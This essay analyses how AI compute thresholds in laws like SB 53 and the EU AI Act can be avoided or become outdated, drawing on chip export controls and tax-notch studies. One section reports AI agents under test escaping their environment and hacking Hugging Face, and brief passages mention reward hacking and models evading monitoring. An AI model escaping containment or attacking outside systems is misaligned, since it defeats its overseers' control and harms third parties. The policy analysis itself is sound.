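Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data creation and abandoned versions. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that V3 had learned from. DeepSeek was not trying to avoid a threshold, and companies often distil models simply because smaller ones are cheaper to run. But a legal definition that also left out the stronger model would give companies another reason to distil.

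The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting only the complete training run and leaving out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers omit much of their work. Their own standard would also exempt some things, namely work that only makes a model safer and free, open models made by others, because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind those models. It would still count open models that the same developer released a few months earlier. To keep developers from stretching these exceptions, it would require them to file an itemised report that an auditor could check.

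They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a model trained from scratch only if it exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. The heaviest duties in the new state laws apply only to companies that exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. When a law requires both, a company can avoid the duties by staying below either one.

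#### Compute spent on answers

A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each request, for example by producing many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it to the model's training total. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they estimate that the efficient amount is about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer used 10^14 instead, the law would, under their proposal, treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train.

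*Beyond Training* (2026) finds no existing threshold regime that attaches duties to the compute spent on each request after training. It adds that this gap differs from the other three because the developer needs no additional training. The gap is also the hardest to repair, because nobody can know before training starts how much of this compute people will later use. The exchange rate also varies by task, since extra compute helps far more in mathematics and programming than in other work.

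Cost limits this gap somewhat. A developer trains a model once but pays for every answer, so Pistillo and Villalobos think using this method just to avoid a threshold could be uneconomic. Cost is a weaker deterrent when a model has few users who each want very good answers.

### Lawful redesign and false reporting

A developer can use any of these gaps without breaking the law. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", meaning conduct that complies with the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and makes economic sense. They found little documented avoision of the AI Act by 2025, and drew most of their precedents from other industries. A regulator can't punish avoision as fraud, so it has to change the definition or use a power such as designation.

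A developer that trains with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, reports 9 × 10^25 and skips its duties is breaking the law. Defenders of thresholds reply that a run of this size is expensive and difficult to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulation and the difficulty of obtaining enough compute would discourage secret frontier runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware for a concealed run would cost $3.8 billion at 10^26 FLOP and $31 million at 10^25, and calls the extra costs "economically unpalatable" today. No company would spend billions to avoid duties that cost $10 million, but the margin is much thinner at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

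A company may not need to hide anything physical, because today's laws rely on the developer's own count of training compute. It could use a well-known data centre and misstate what the chips did there. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that those who operate or monitor computing facilities may be able to verify the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, calls it an unverified assumption that regulators can reliably measure training compute or rely on reports of it.

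In the American states, the risk of discovery matters more than the fines. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in all three states. If the duties cost $10 million, a company that cared only about a single fine would save money by violating them, even if it were certain to be caught. The other consequences of discovery should deter it, such as penalties for repeated violations, lost customers and employees willing to testify. The AI Act's fines can rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which makes cheating less profitable.

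Better enforcement would address only half of the problem. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the threshold remain harmless. Audits and whistleblowers can help with monitoring, but they can't keep a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP from becoming dangerous. Developers have commercial reasons to get more capability out of each operation, even where the law gives them no reason to.

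## The case that technical change, not publicity, weakens compute thresholds

A compute threshold would become less useful each year even if no developer planned a model around the law, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps changing. Sara Hooker makes this argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written while she ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, takes a similar view in his Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. If they are right, keeping the threshold secret would do little to keep it useful.

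Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can improve a model by cleaning its training data, fine-tuning it on instructions and human preferences, or letting it look up documents and use other software. Most of these methods add little to the total compute used in training.

In one of her comparisons, Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 with 180 billion. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in size, because Meta trained its model on far more text. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10^23 for Llama, roughly a fifth as much. One pair of models proves little, since Falcon may have used compute inefficiently. Supporting the argument requires evidence from many models and a way to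 separate two trends that affect a fixed threshold in opposite ways.

### More models above the line

Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from 10 in 2026 to more than 200 in 2030, slightly more than doubling each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 will exceed the American threshold of 10^26.

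A compute threshold is meant to give a regulator a short list of the most advanced models, which it can do if it covers ten models but not if it covers 200. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a run that matches today's largest will be a sixteenth the size of the largest in two years. A fixed threshold would then cover many more models, and a regulator with enough staff to study ten closely would have to pick those ten from a much longer list.

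Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay about the same, provided the developer of the largest model disclosed the compute used to train it.

Forecasts like these extrapolate from outsiders' estimates of how much compute companies use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise relied on outside analysts when it reported, soon after California passed SB 53, that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. If outsiders overestimate compute use, the forecasts will be too high.

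### Strong models below it

The second trend is that developers need less and less compute to reach a given ability. If training methods become g times more efficient each year, the time until a tenfold saving is

years = 1 ÷ log10(g)

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, one that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years, or in 1.3 years if the factor is six.

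The threefold figure is close to an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They compared models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted standard texts, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times, so a sixfold gain is slightly above that range. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

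The last column of this table applies each rate to the years since October 2023, when Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold.

| Assumed rate | Yearly gain | Time to a tenfold saving | Compute needed in December 2026 for an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (Reason Foundation) | 1.7× | 4.4 years | 2 × 10^25 |
| Doubling every 9 months (*The Role of Compute Thresholds*) | 2.5× | 2.5 years | 6 × 10^24 |
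| Threefold a year | 3× | 2.1 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold a year | 6× | 1.3 years | 4 × 10^23 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could now train a model with that ability using a fifth of the compute. At the other three rates, the model would fall below both the American and European thresholds.

These figures are rough. No known model had used 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, so the officials who chose the number were guessing what such a model could do. Ho and colleagues also measured only text prediction, not dangerous abilities.

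Training efficiency may also improve faster in future than it has so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If efficiency gains sped up by the same factor, two years of progress would fit into one, so a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold and a tenfold saving would take about a year. But METR studied a single company, and its finding concerns AI development in general, not just training efficiency. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish admits that this makes METR's work harder to check.

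### Raise the threshold or lower it?

A legislature would have to raise a compute threshold about fourfold each year to keep covering only the largest models, but cut it to a third each year to keep covering models with the same abilities. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the threshold after two years would be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the first case and 1.1 × 10^25 in the second, so no single number could do both. The Reason Foundation criticizes fixed thresholds for missing efficient new models while still covering old, inefficient ones.

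Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on why a model is dangerous. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one, so if that is the worry, the threshold should fall as it takes less compute to train a model with that ability. If the worry is a new ability that nobody has prepared for, the leading models matter most, and the threshold should rise as their training compute grows. Cyberattacks may be closer to the second case, because defenders can use the newest models to find and fix the flaws that an older model would exploit.

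A legislature concerned about both would need more than one threshold, or a compute threshold combined with something else. A threshold that wrongly covers a harmless model creates some paperwork for its developer, but one that misses a dangerous model may leave it without any outside scrutiny.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, the claim that leading models could fall below 10^26 FLOP rested mostly on extrapolation. On 4 December, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on his statement by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that these included some models at the frontier of AI capabilities and that some used far less. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's use of compute. He attributed much of the recent progress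 to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

This is better evidence of drift than the calculations above, because it concerns leading models that people use. But McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and didn't explain what he counted. If he meant only pre-training, some of these models could still exceed the threshold by California's count, which according to the Carnegie Endowment includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

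No outsider has audited the claim. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and getting more from its computers than its rivals do would appeal to investors. But the claim is more credible because it gives lawmakers a reason to regulate more of Anthropic's models. It doesn't prove that Anthropic is trying to avoid regulation, since smaller training runs save money regardless of the law.

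If McCandlish's count matches the legal one, SB 53 has a sizeable gap. The law requires a transparency report only for models above 10^26 FLOP, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so a Claude model below the threshold needs none. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, so parts of the law still apply to it. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but the law wouldn't require another company to publish one for a similar model.

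Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published data on the same day that help explain how models can improve so much without much more compute. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had proposed that all companies accept a limit on pre-training loss. Pre-training loss is a model's error in predicting text after the first phase of training, and a lower number is better. Kaplan compared it with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index from Epoch AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

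| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

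These figures are a stronger objection to Pachocki's proposal than to the American thresholds, because the state laws include reinforcement learning in the compute they count. But including it may not help much when it improves models with so little compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for o1 is right, reasoning training added less than 10% to the compute counted under these laws and raised the model's score by 15.5 points.

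Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate pre-training loss. A limit on it might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. He would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the companies.

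### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California's government said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

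The attack may instead have fallen outside the law because of how the law defines an incident. According to the National Law Review, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. The attack isn't known to have injured anyone. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but an analysis by the California State Assembly says that means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Another category, which covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls, is closer to what happened. Even so, if the lack of an injury kept the attack outside the law, a lower compute threshold wouldn't have made it reportable.

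After a series of such incidents, Governor Newsom asked four outside experts to advise on changes to California's AI laws, and the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November. Its recommendations would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would have 48 hours to report most serious incidents instead of 15 days. CalMatters, a California news organisation, published a list of the recommendations that also includes emergency shutdown orders and licensed auditors but does not include lowering the compute threshold.

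The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for drift, because SB 53 is at least as likely to have missed it by defining harm too narrowly as by setting the compute threshold too high. Neither explanation depends on publicity, since the attack would have fallen outside the law even if OpenAI had not known the threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25

According to McCandlish, Anthropic supported SB 53 but called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. That belief is hard to test while its rivals keep their training compute totals secret.

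David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected that the threshold is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models, so it would cover much less capable systems. He also argued that compliance costs would burden small companies most, while large ones could easily absorb them.

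McCandlish's disclosure weakens the first objection. The largest models may well take 10^27 FLOP, but if some leading Claude models take less than 10^26, they use less than ten times the proposed threshold. A law that starts at 10^26 to exempt less capable systems would then exempt those Claude models too.

Sacks's point about small companies is stronger, at least against a threshold that applies to companies of every size. A well-funded start-up can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If a legislature kept California's revenue test and changed the compute threshold only for companies earning more than $500 million a year, start-ups earning less would have no new duties. It is unclear from EconoTimes' summary whether Sacks took into account that the proposal is limited to large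 developers.

Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic can bear fixed compliance costs more easily than a small competitor can, even if it pays more than its large rivals. Sacks invests in technology companies for a living, and some of them would prefer fewer rules.

Lowering the threshold would also help only for a limited time. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the new threshold in about two years. And if nearly every serious model from a large developer takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the law's coverage would depend mostly on company size and no longer much on the compute threshold.

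### Triggers based on the company

Some authors would make company size the main test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes placing duties on the company rather than on each model. The trigger could be a company's annual spending on AI research and development. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has also argued for company-based triggers such as revenue.

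A company-based rule would solve much of the drift problem for large developers. Suppose the rule applied to any company that spends at least $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that learns to train the same model with a third of the compute will usually spend the savings on a better model, so it would still be covered. The regulator wouldn't have to decide how to count distillation or synthetic data, because the duties would no longer depend on any one model's total compute. A company-based rule can also cover models that a developer uses internally and never releases.

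But the same efficiency gains also create a problem for rules aimed at large developers. If training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today and the cost falls threefold each year, it will cost less than $4 million in three years. Many small companies could then afford it, and the rules would not cover them. A company-based trigger therefore makes sense if the greatest danger comes from new abilities at the frontier, but it does little about an old ability that stays dangerous as it spreads.

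A test based on revenue instead of research spending would miss a laboratory that spends billions on research but has no revenue because it hasn't released a product. On its own, a revenue test would also cover companies that don't develop AI, such as a supermarket chain that earns far more than $500 million. This is why the state laws combine the revenue test with a compute threshold.

Research spending is closer to what the regulator cares about, but accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. A company near the limit would have a reason to record some of them as something else. A published spending threshold would also be a notch, as a compute threshold is.

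The people making these proposals have interests too. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53. He wrote the paper on company-based rules before he joined, and any sensible spending threshold would cover OpenAI. But a company that releases models often might prefer general oversight to a separate check on each model. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that a revenue test would exempt.

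Lawmakers have begun to move in this direction. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, the federal FRONTIER Act would require full licensing only from companies with very large revenues and AI spending. In California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow. Wiblin describes the same standards as binding on every large frontier company. The legislature would have to decide which companies the standards cover, because a rule for all AI companies would need no compute threshold, while a rule for large frontier companies would have to define "frontier".

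The California plan would also use compute in a new way. Each quarter, companies would report how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could then cap that share if the risk became too great. McCandlish likewise argues that policy should consider how fast AI is speeding up research as well as the size of individual training runs.

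A cap on the share of a company's computing power used for AI research would not need regular changes just because companies bought more chips. If the cap were 30%, a company that doubled its computing power would still have to keep at least 70% for other purposes. But the capped share would produce more research each year as AI systems improved, so the cap would also weaken over time. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by relabelling their work. A state that replaced its threshold for training runs with such a cap would worry less about how much compute a model took and more about how companies say they use their computers.

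## Do companies design their products to published limits?

The avoidance argument is easiest to test where both the legal limit and the product's specifications are public, as they are for American controls on chip exports to China. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has changed its limits several times, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed new chips to stay within them.

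### The first limits and the A800

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits: a data transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and a processing score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

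The transfer rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 chip had a rate of exactly 600 GB/s. A month after the rule, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement, the A800, with a rate of 400 GB/s. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that customers could reprogram to reach the limit.

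Nvidia then adapted its next flagship, the H100, for China as the H800. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* cites an industry source who put the H800's transfer rate at about half the H100's, though Nvidia gave no figure. Reuters also reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800.

Nvidia had a strong reason to design to the limits, because the rule put about $400 million in expected quarterly sales at risk, according to Fortune (2023). The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by cutting the transfer rate and leaving processing power largely unchanged.

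Nvidia could also respond before the rule was published. It had known since late August 2022 that the government was restricting the A100, and the A800 went into production in the third quarter. Anyone who looks for changes in behaviour only from the date a limit is published could therefore start too late.

### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips outside the first limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The new rule stopped using the transfer rate, as a bureau press release explains, and added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips.

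The new rule also had two tiers. Exporters needed a licence for the most powerful chips. For a middle tier, they only had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to object. The table shows the thresholds for these duties for data-centre chips, and where three new Nvidia chips for China fell relative to them.

| Processing score | Chips that needed a notification or a licence | Nvidia's chips for China |
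|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None | L2 (score 1,544, density 5.2) |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density of 3.2 or more | L20 (score 1,912, density 3.13) and H20 (score 2,368, density 2.9) |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density of 1.6 or more | None |
| 4,800 or more | All | None |

Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* published the chips' figures before Nvidia had confirmed the products. If the figures are right, the H20's score is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, the L20's density is 2.2% below 3.2, and the L2's score is 3.5% below 1,600. Three chips would be very unlikely to land that close to three different limits by chance. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the H20 as a downgraded chip designed specifically to comply.

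Nvidia responded quickly to the new rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023. On 9 November, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) had already reported that customers would soon be able to buy all three of the company's new chips for China.

Nvidia did something similar with gaming cards, which needed a licence only if their score reached 4,800. The RTX 4090 was above that limit, so Nvidia sold a slightly weaker RTX 4090D in China, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*. Nvidia could not relabel a data-centre chip as a gaming card, because officials planned to judge a chip's purpose from its technical features.

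All three data-centre chips also stayed below the middle tier, where the exporter only had to send a notification. The government could still block a sale after a notification, so this tier was closer to a licence than to a reporting duty. The chips are therefore weak evidence against the idea that phasing duties in reduces avoidance, since phasing in works better when the first duty is light.

The H20 was weak only in the features that the rule measured. It could exchange data with other chips at 900 GB/s, well above the old limit of 600 GB/s, and read from its own memory at 4 terabytes per second (TB/s). Patel and colleagues reported that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read the model's parameters from memory, so a chip with modest processing power can still do it well.

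Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI work in China, she would "control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). Her department had taken a year to deal with Nvidia's previous workaround, according to The Economist's *Picking losers*. Nvidia's H20 chip then stayed outside the licence requirement for about 18 months.

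### Memory limits, a revenue deal and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory bandwidth or transfer rates, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025). Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory, was one of the H20's strengths. By late May, TrendForce expected Nvidia to release a weaker chip for China that used a different type of memory.

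That chip, the RTX6000D, has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, about 0.1% below the new limit of 1.4 TB/s (1,400 GB/s). But according to The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*, large Chinese customers showed little interest. The limit may finally have been low enough to make a compliant chip unattractive. Customers may also have been waiting for a better chip, since the government had by then reversed its ban on the H20 and Nvidia was planning the more powerful B30A.

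The government let H20 sales resume but expected 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025). The Standard reported that H20 shipments had still not started, partly because Nvidia had to resolve issues with the deal. Without a published condition, Nvidia had no number to design around, but it was also unsure how to sell a product that the government had agreed to allow.

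President Trump later refused to allow sales of the B30A but approved sales of the H200, a more advanced version of the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions for licences to export the H200 and equivalent chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, attributes the approval to "relentless lobbying" by Nvidia.

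A company has less need to design around a limit if it can persuade the government to loosen it. The government's change of policy raised the processing power of the chips China could buy far more than any of Nvidia's redesigns did. Nvidia engineered the H20 to within about 1% of the limit, while the new policy let China buy chips more than six times as powerful.

### What the export limits achieved

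A limit can still work when companies build products just below it. The Commerce Department's first chip limits failed to the extent that compliant chips could still do what the government wanted to prevent. If chips below those limits had been much worse for training AI, as the department believed, it would have had no reason to object to the A800.

By that standard, the 2022 limits did poorly. A year later, the government concluded that chips the limits didn't cover were nearly as good for training as those they did. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 Chinese companies were using the H800 to train AI without significant problems. However, Wayne Lam, an analyst quoted by Lee, called the A800's lower transfer rate a clear downgrade for data centres with thousands of chips.

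The 2023 limits did more because they made training more expensive. To match the processing power of one H200, a Chinese company would need more than six H20s, which The Standard priced at $10,000 to $12,000 each. That would cost over $60,000, plus the electricity and networking for six chips instead of one. The limits did much less to restrict running models.

Estimates of the overall effect are far less certain. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* forecasts that, without any exports or smuggling, chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China. It forecasts that unrestricted exports of the H200 would reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. IFP's analysis of the B30A estimates a lead of 31 times under a complete ban and less than four times if the government allowed exports of that chip. These forecasts compare a ban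 with exports of powerful chips, so they don't measure what a limit achieves when a company sells millions of dollars' worth of chips just below it.

### Taxpayers and French firms

Nvidia is one company with an unusual amount of money at stake. Two economic studies cover far more people and firms, and both used records detailed enough to measure clustering.

Kleven and Waseem used Pakistani income tax records to count how many people reported each level of income. They estimated how many would have reported incomes near a notch if the tax had not jumped there, by fitting a smooth curve to the counts at incomes further away. They then compared the curve with the actual counts to measure the size of the cluster and of the gap.

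Suppose the tax rate on a person's whole income rises from 10% to 12.5% at 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns just over that amount owes an extra 12,500 rupees. To take home as much as a person who earns 500,000, they would have to earn

450,000 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 514,000 rupees

Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers just below such notches, even though many others didn't react. They also concluded that people's underlying sensitivity to tax rates was modest. A sudden jump in cost can therefore cause a lot of avoidance even among people who would hardly react to an ordinary tax increase.

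French employment law is a closer match for AI regulation, because crossing the line brings organisational duties instead of a tax. Once a firm has 50 employees, it must, among other things, set up a works council, share profits with its workers and follow stricter rules on large layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that in 2000, about 400 manufacturing firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50. Without the rules, the two numbers should have been nearly the same.

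The economists estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. This kept many firms at 49 employees, but the most productive ones still grew far beyond 50. The notch model predicts a similar pattern for compute thresholds.

The cluster in the French figures shows that firms respond to the rule but not how they do it. A firm that reports 49 employees may have stopped hiring, hired temporary workers instead or miscounted. A cluster of AI models below a compute threshold wouldn't show how developers had responded either, because they could have trained smaller models or moved some of the work into categories that the law doesn't count.

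### Why avoidance in AI training would be hard to see

Repeating the French study for AI would mean counting training runs just below and just above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But AI researchers mostly have only outside estimates of compute, whereas the economists had official records on whole populations of taxpayers and firms.

In the earlier example, a $10 million duty led developers to avoid the range between 1 and 1.33 times the threshold. If about two-thirds of outside estimates are within a factor of two of the truth, a model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute would have about a one-in-three chance of appearing above 1.33 times the threshold, and the same chance of appearing below 0.75 times. These errors would spread the cluster of models at the threshold across the gap above it, so a researcher might see neither the cluster nor the gap.

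There are also too few large models. Imagine 30 training runs in a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Without any avoidance, about two of them would fall between 1 and 1.33 × 10^26. The chance that none would is

(1 − 0.062)^30 ≈ 15%

An empty gap would therefore prove little, even if the researcher knew every total exactly. But with 100 runs, the same gap would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. This kind of study could become practical within a few years if the number of large models grows as forecasters expect and researchers have much better data on each model.

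A regulator relying on reports under the American state laws would miss some of the evidence, because a developer whose largest model took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, has nothing to report. The European Commission has better access to this information, because duties to document general-purpose models begin far below 10^25 FLOP. American legislatures could get similar information by requiring developers to report their compute totals confidentially from, say, a third of the threshold upwards.

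Yew and colleagues reported that few cases of companies designing around the AI Act had been documented. This is weak evidence that companies weren't doing so, because outsiders can see little and the Act was still new in 2025.

### Telling avoidance from efficiency

Better data would still not show why a company stayed below a threshold. The low compute totals that McCandlish disclosed for Anthropic's Claude models could reflect better training methods, a wish to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold, or both. His remark that some models took far less compute fits the first explanation better, because a developer that only wanted to avoid the threshold would have no reason to go so far below it.

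Efficiency gains should reduce compute totals for models of all sizes, without the cluster and gap that avoidance leaves around a threshold. But the thresholds are round numbers, and engineers may plan budgets in round numbers too, which could also produce a cluster. Tax researchers face the same problem because people often report round incomes. They can compare incomes around a notch with those around other round numbers where the tax doesn't change. For AI, a researcher could check whether developers that operate only in the United States also cluster below 10^25 FLOP, where American law imposes no duties.

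Timing would also help distinguish avoidance of the threshold from gains in efficiency. The American threshold has stayed at 10^26 FLOP while the states have been attaching duties to it in stages. If companies are avoiding the threshold, the cluster below it should grow as the duties get heavier. There is no reason to expect efficiency gains to follow the same schedule. Because a company can plan a training run months ahead and will usually know about a bill long before it takes effect, a researcher should look for changes from the time when a law became likely.

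It would also help to compare developers that face different duties. American companies below the revenue threshold have less reason to stay under 10^26 FLOP, but they also tend to have fewer chips, which could keep their models small anyway. It is therefore fairer to compare how each group changes when the law does. If large companies start to cluster below 10^26 FLOP after a new duty begins and small ones don't, avoidance becomes the more likely explanation. Chinese developers would make a poor comparison group because export limits restrict the chips they can buy.

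Nvidia reduced the features that counted towards the limits and kept others strong. A developer avoiding a compute threshold might similarly rely more on compute that the law leaves out, such as the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. This shift would be another sign of designing to the limit, but an ambiguous one on its own, since distillation saves money anyway. The evidence would be stronger if the shift happened mainly among developers close to the threshold.

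Avoidance was much easier to identify in the chip market. Nvidia sold the A100 in countries where the limit did not apply and the A800 in China, so anyone could see what the rule had changed. AI developers usually offer the same model in many countries, and nobody outside the company can see the larger model it might have trained without a limit. The best evidence would be the developer's planning documents, which an auditor or regulator could check to see whether the company shortened a training run and what reason it gave.

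### How far chips and taxes are like training runs

Avoiding the limits cost Nvidia little compared with the revenue it protected. At $400 million a quarter, sales to China were worth about $1.6 billion a year, and the company could earn much of it by weakening a chip it had already designed. Its American competitors faced the same limits, so customers in China couldn't buy a better chip from them and bore most of the loss from the weaker product.

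An AI developer that shrinks a training run bears more of the cost itself. Its competitors can accept the duties, train larger models and offer customers a better product. In the earlier example, a developer planning a run far above the threshold would lose much more by shrinking it than by accepting the duties. The leading companies are therefore unlikely to copy Nvidia by giving up large amounts of compute.

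The French firms are a better guide to how smaller developers would behave. A company that would otherwise be 10% above the threshold gives up little by staying below it, much like a firm that stays at 49 employees. It may still keep up with its competitors if it can compensate with better data or methods that the law doesn't count. Such a company might still train a dangerous model, so its avoidance of the threshold would matter even if the leading companies didn't try to stay below it.

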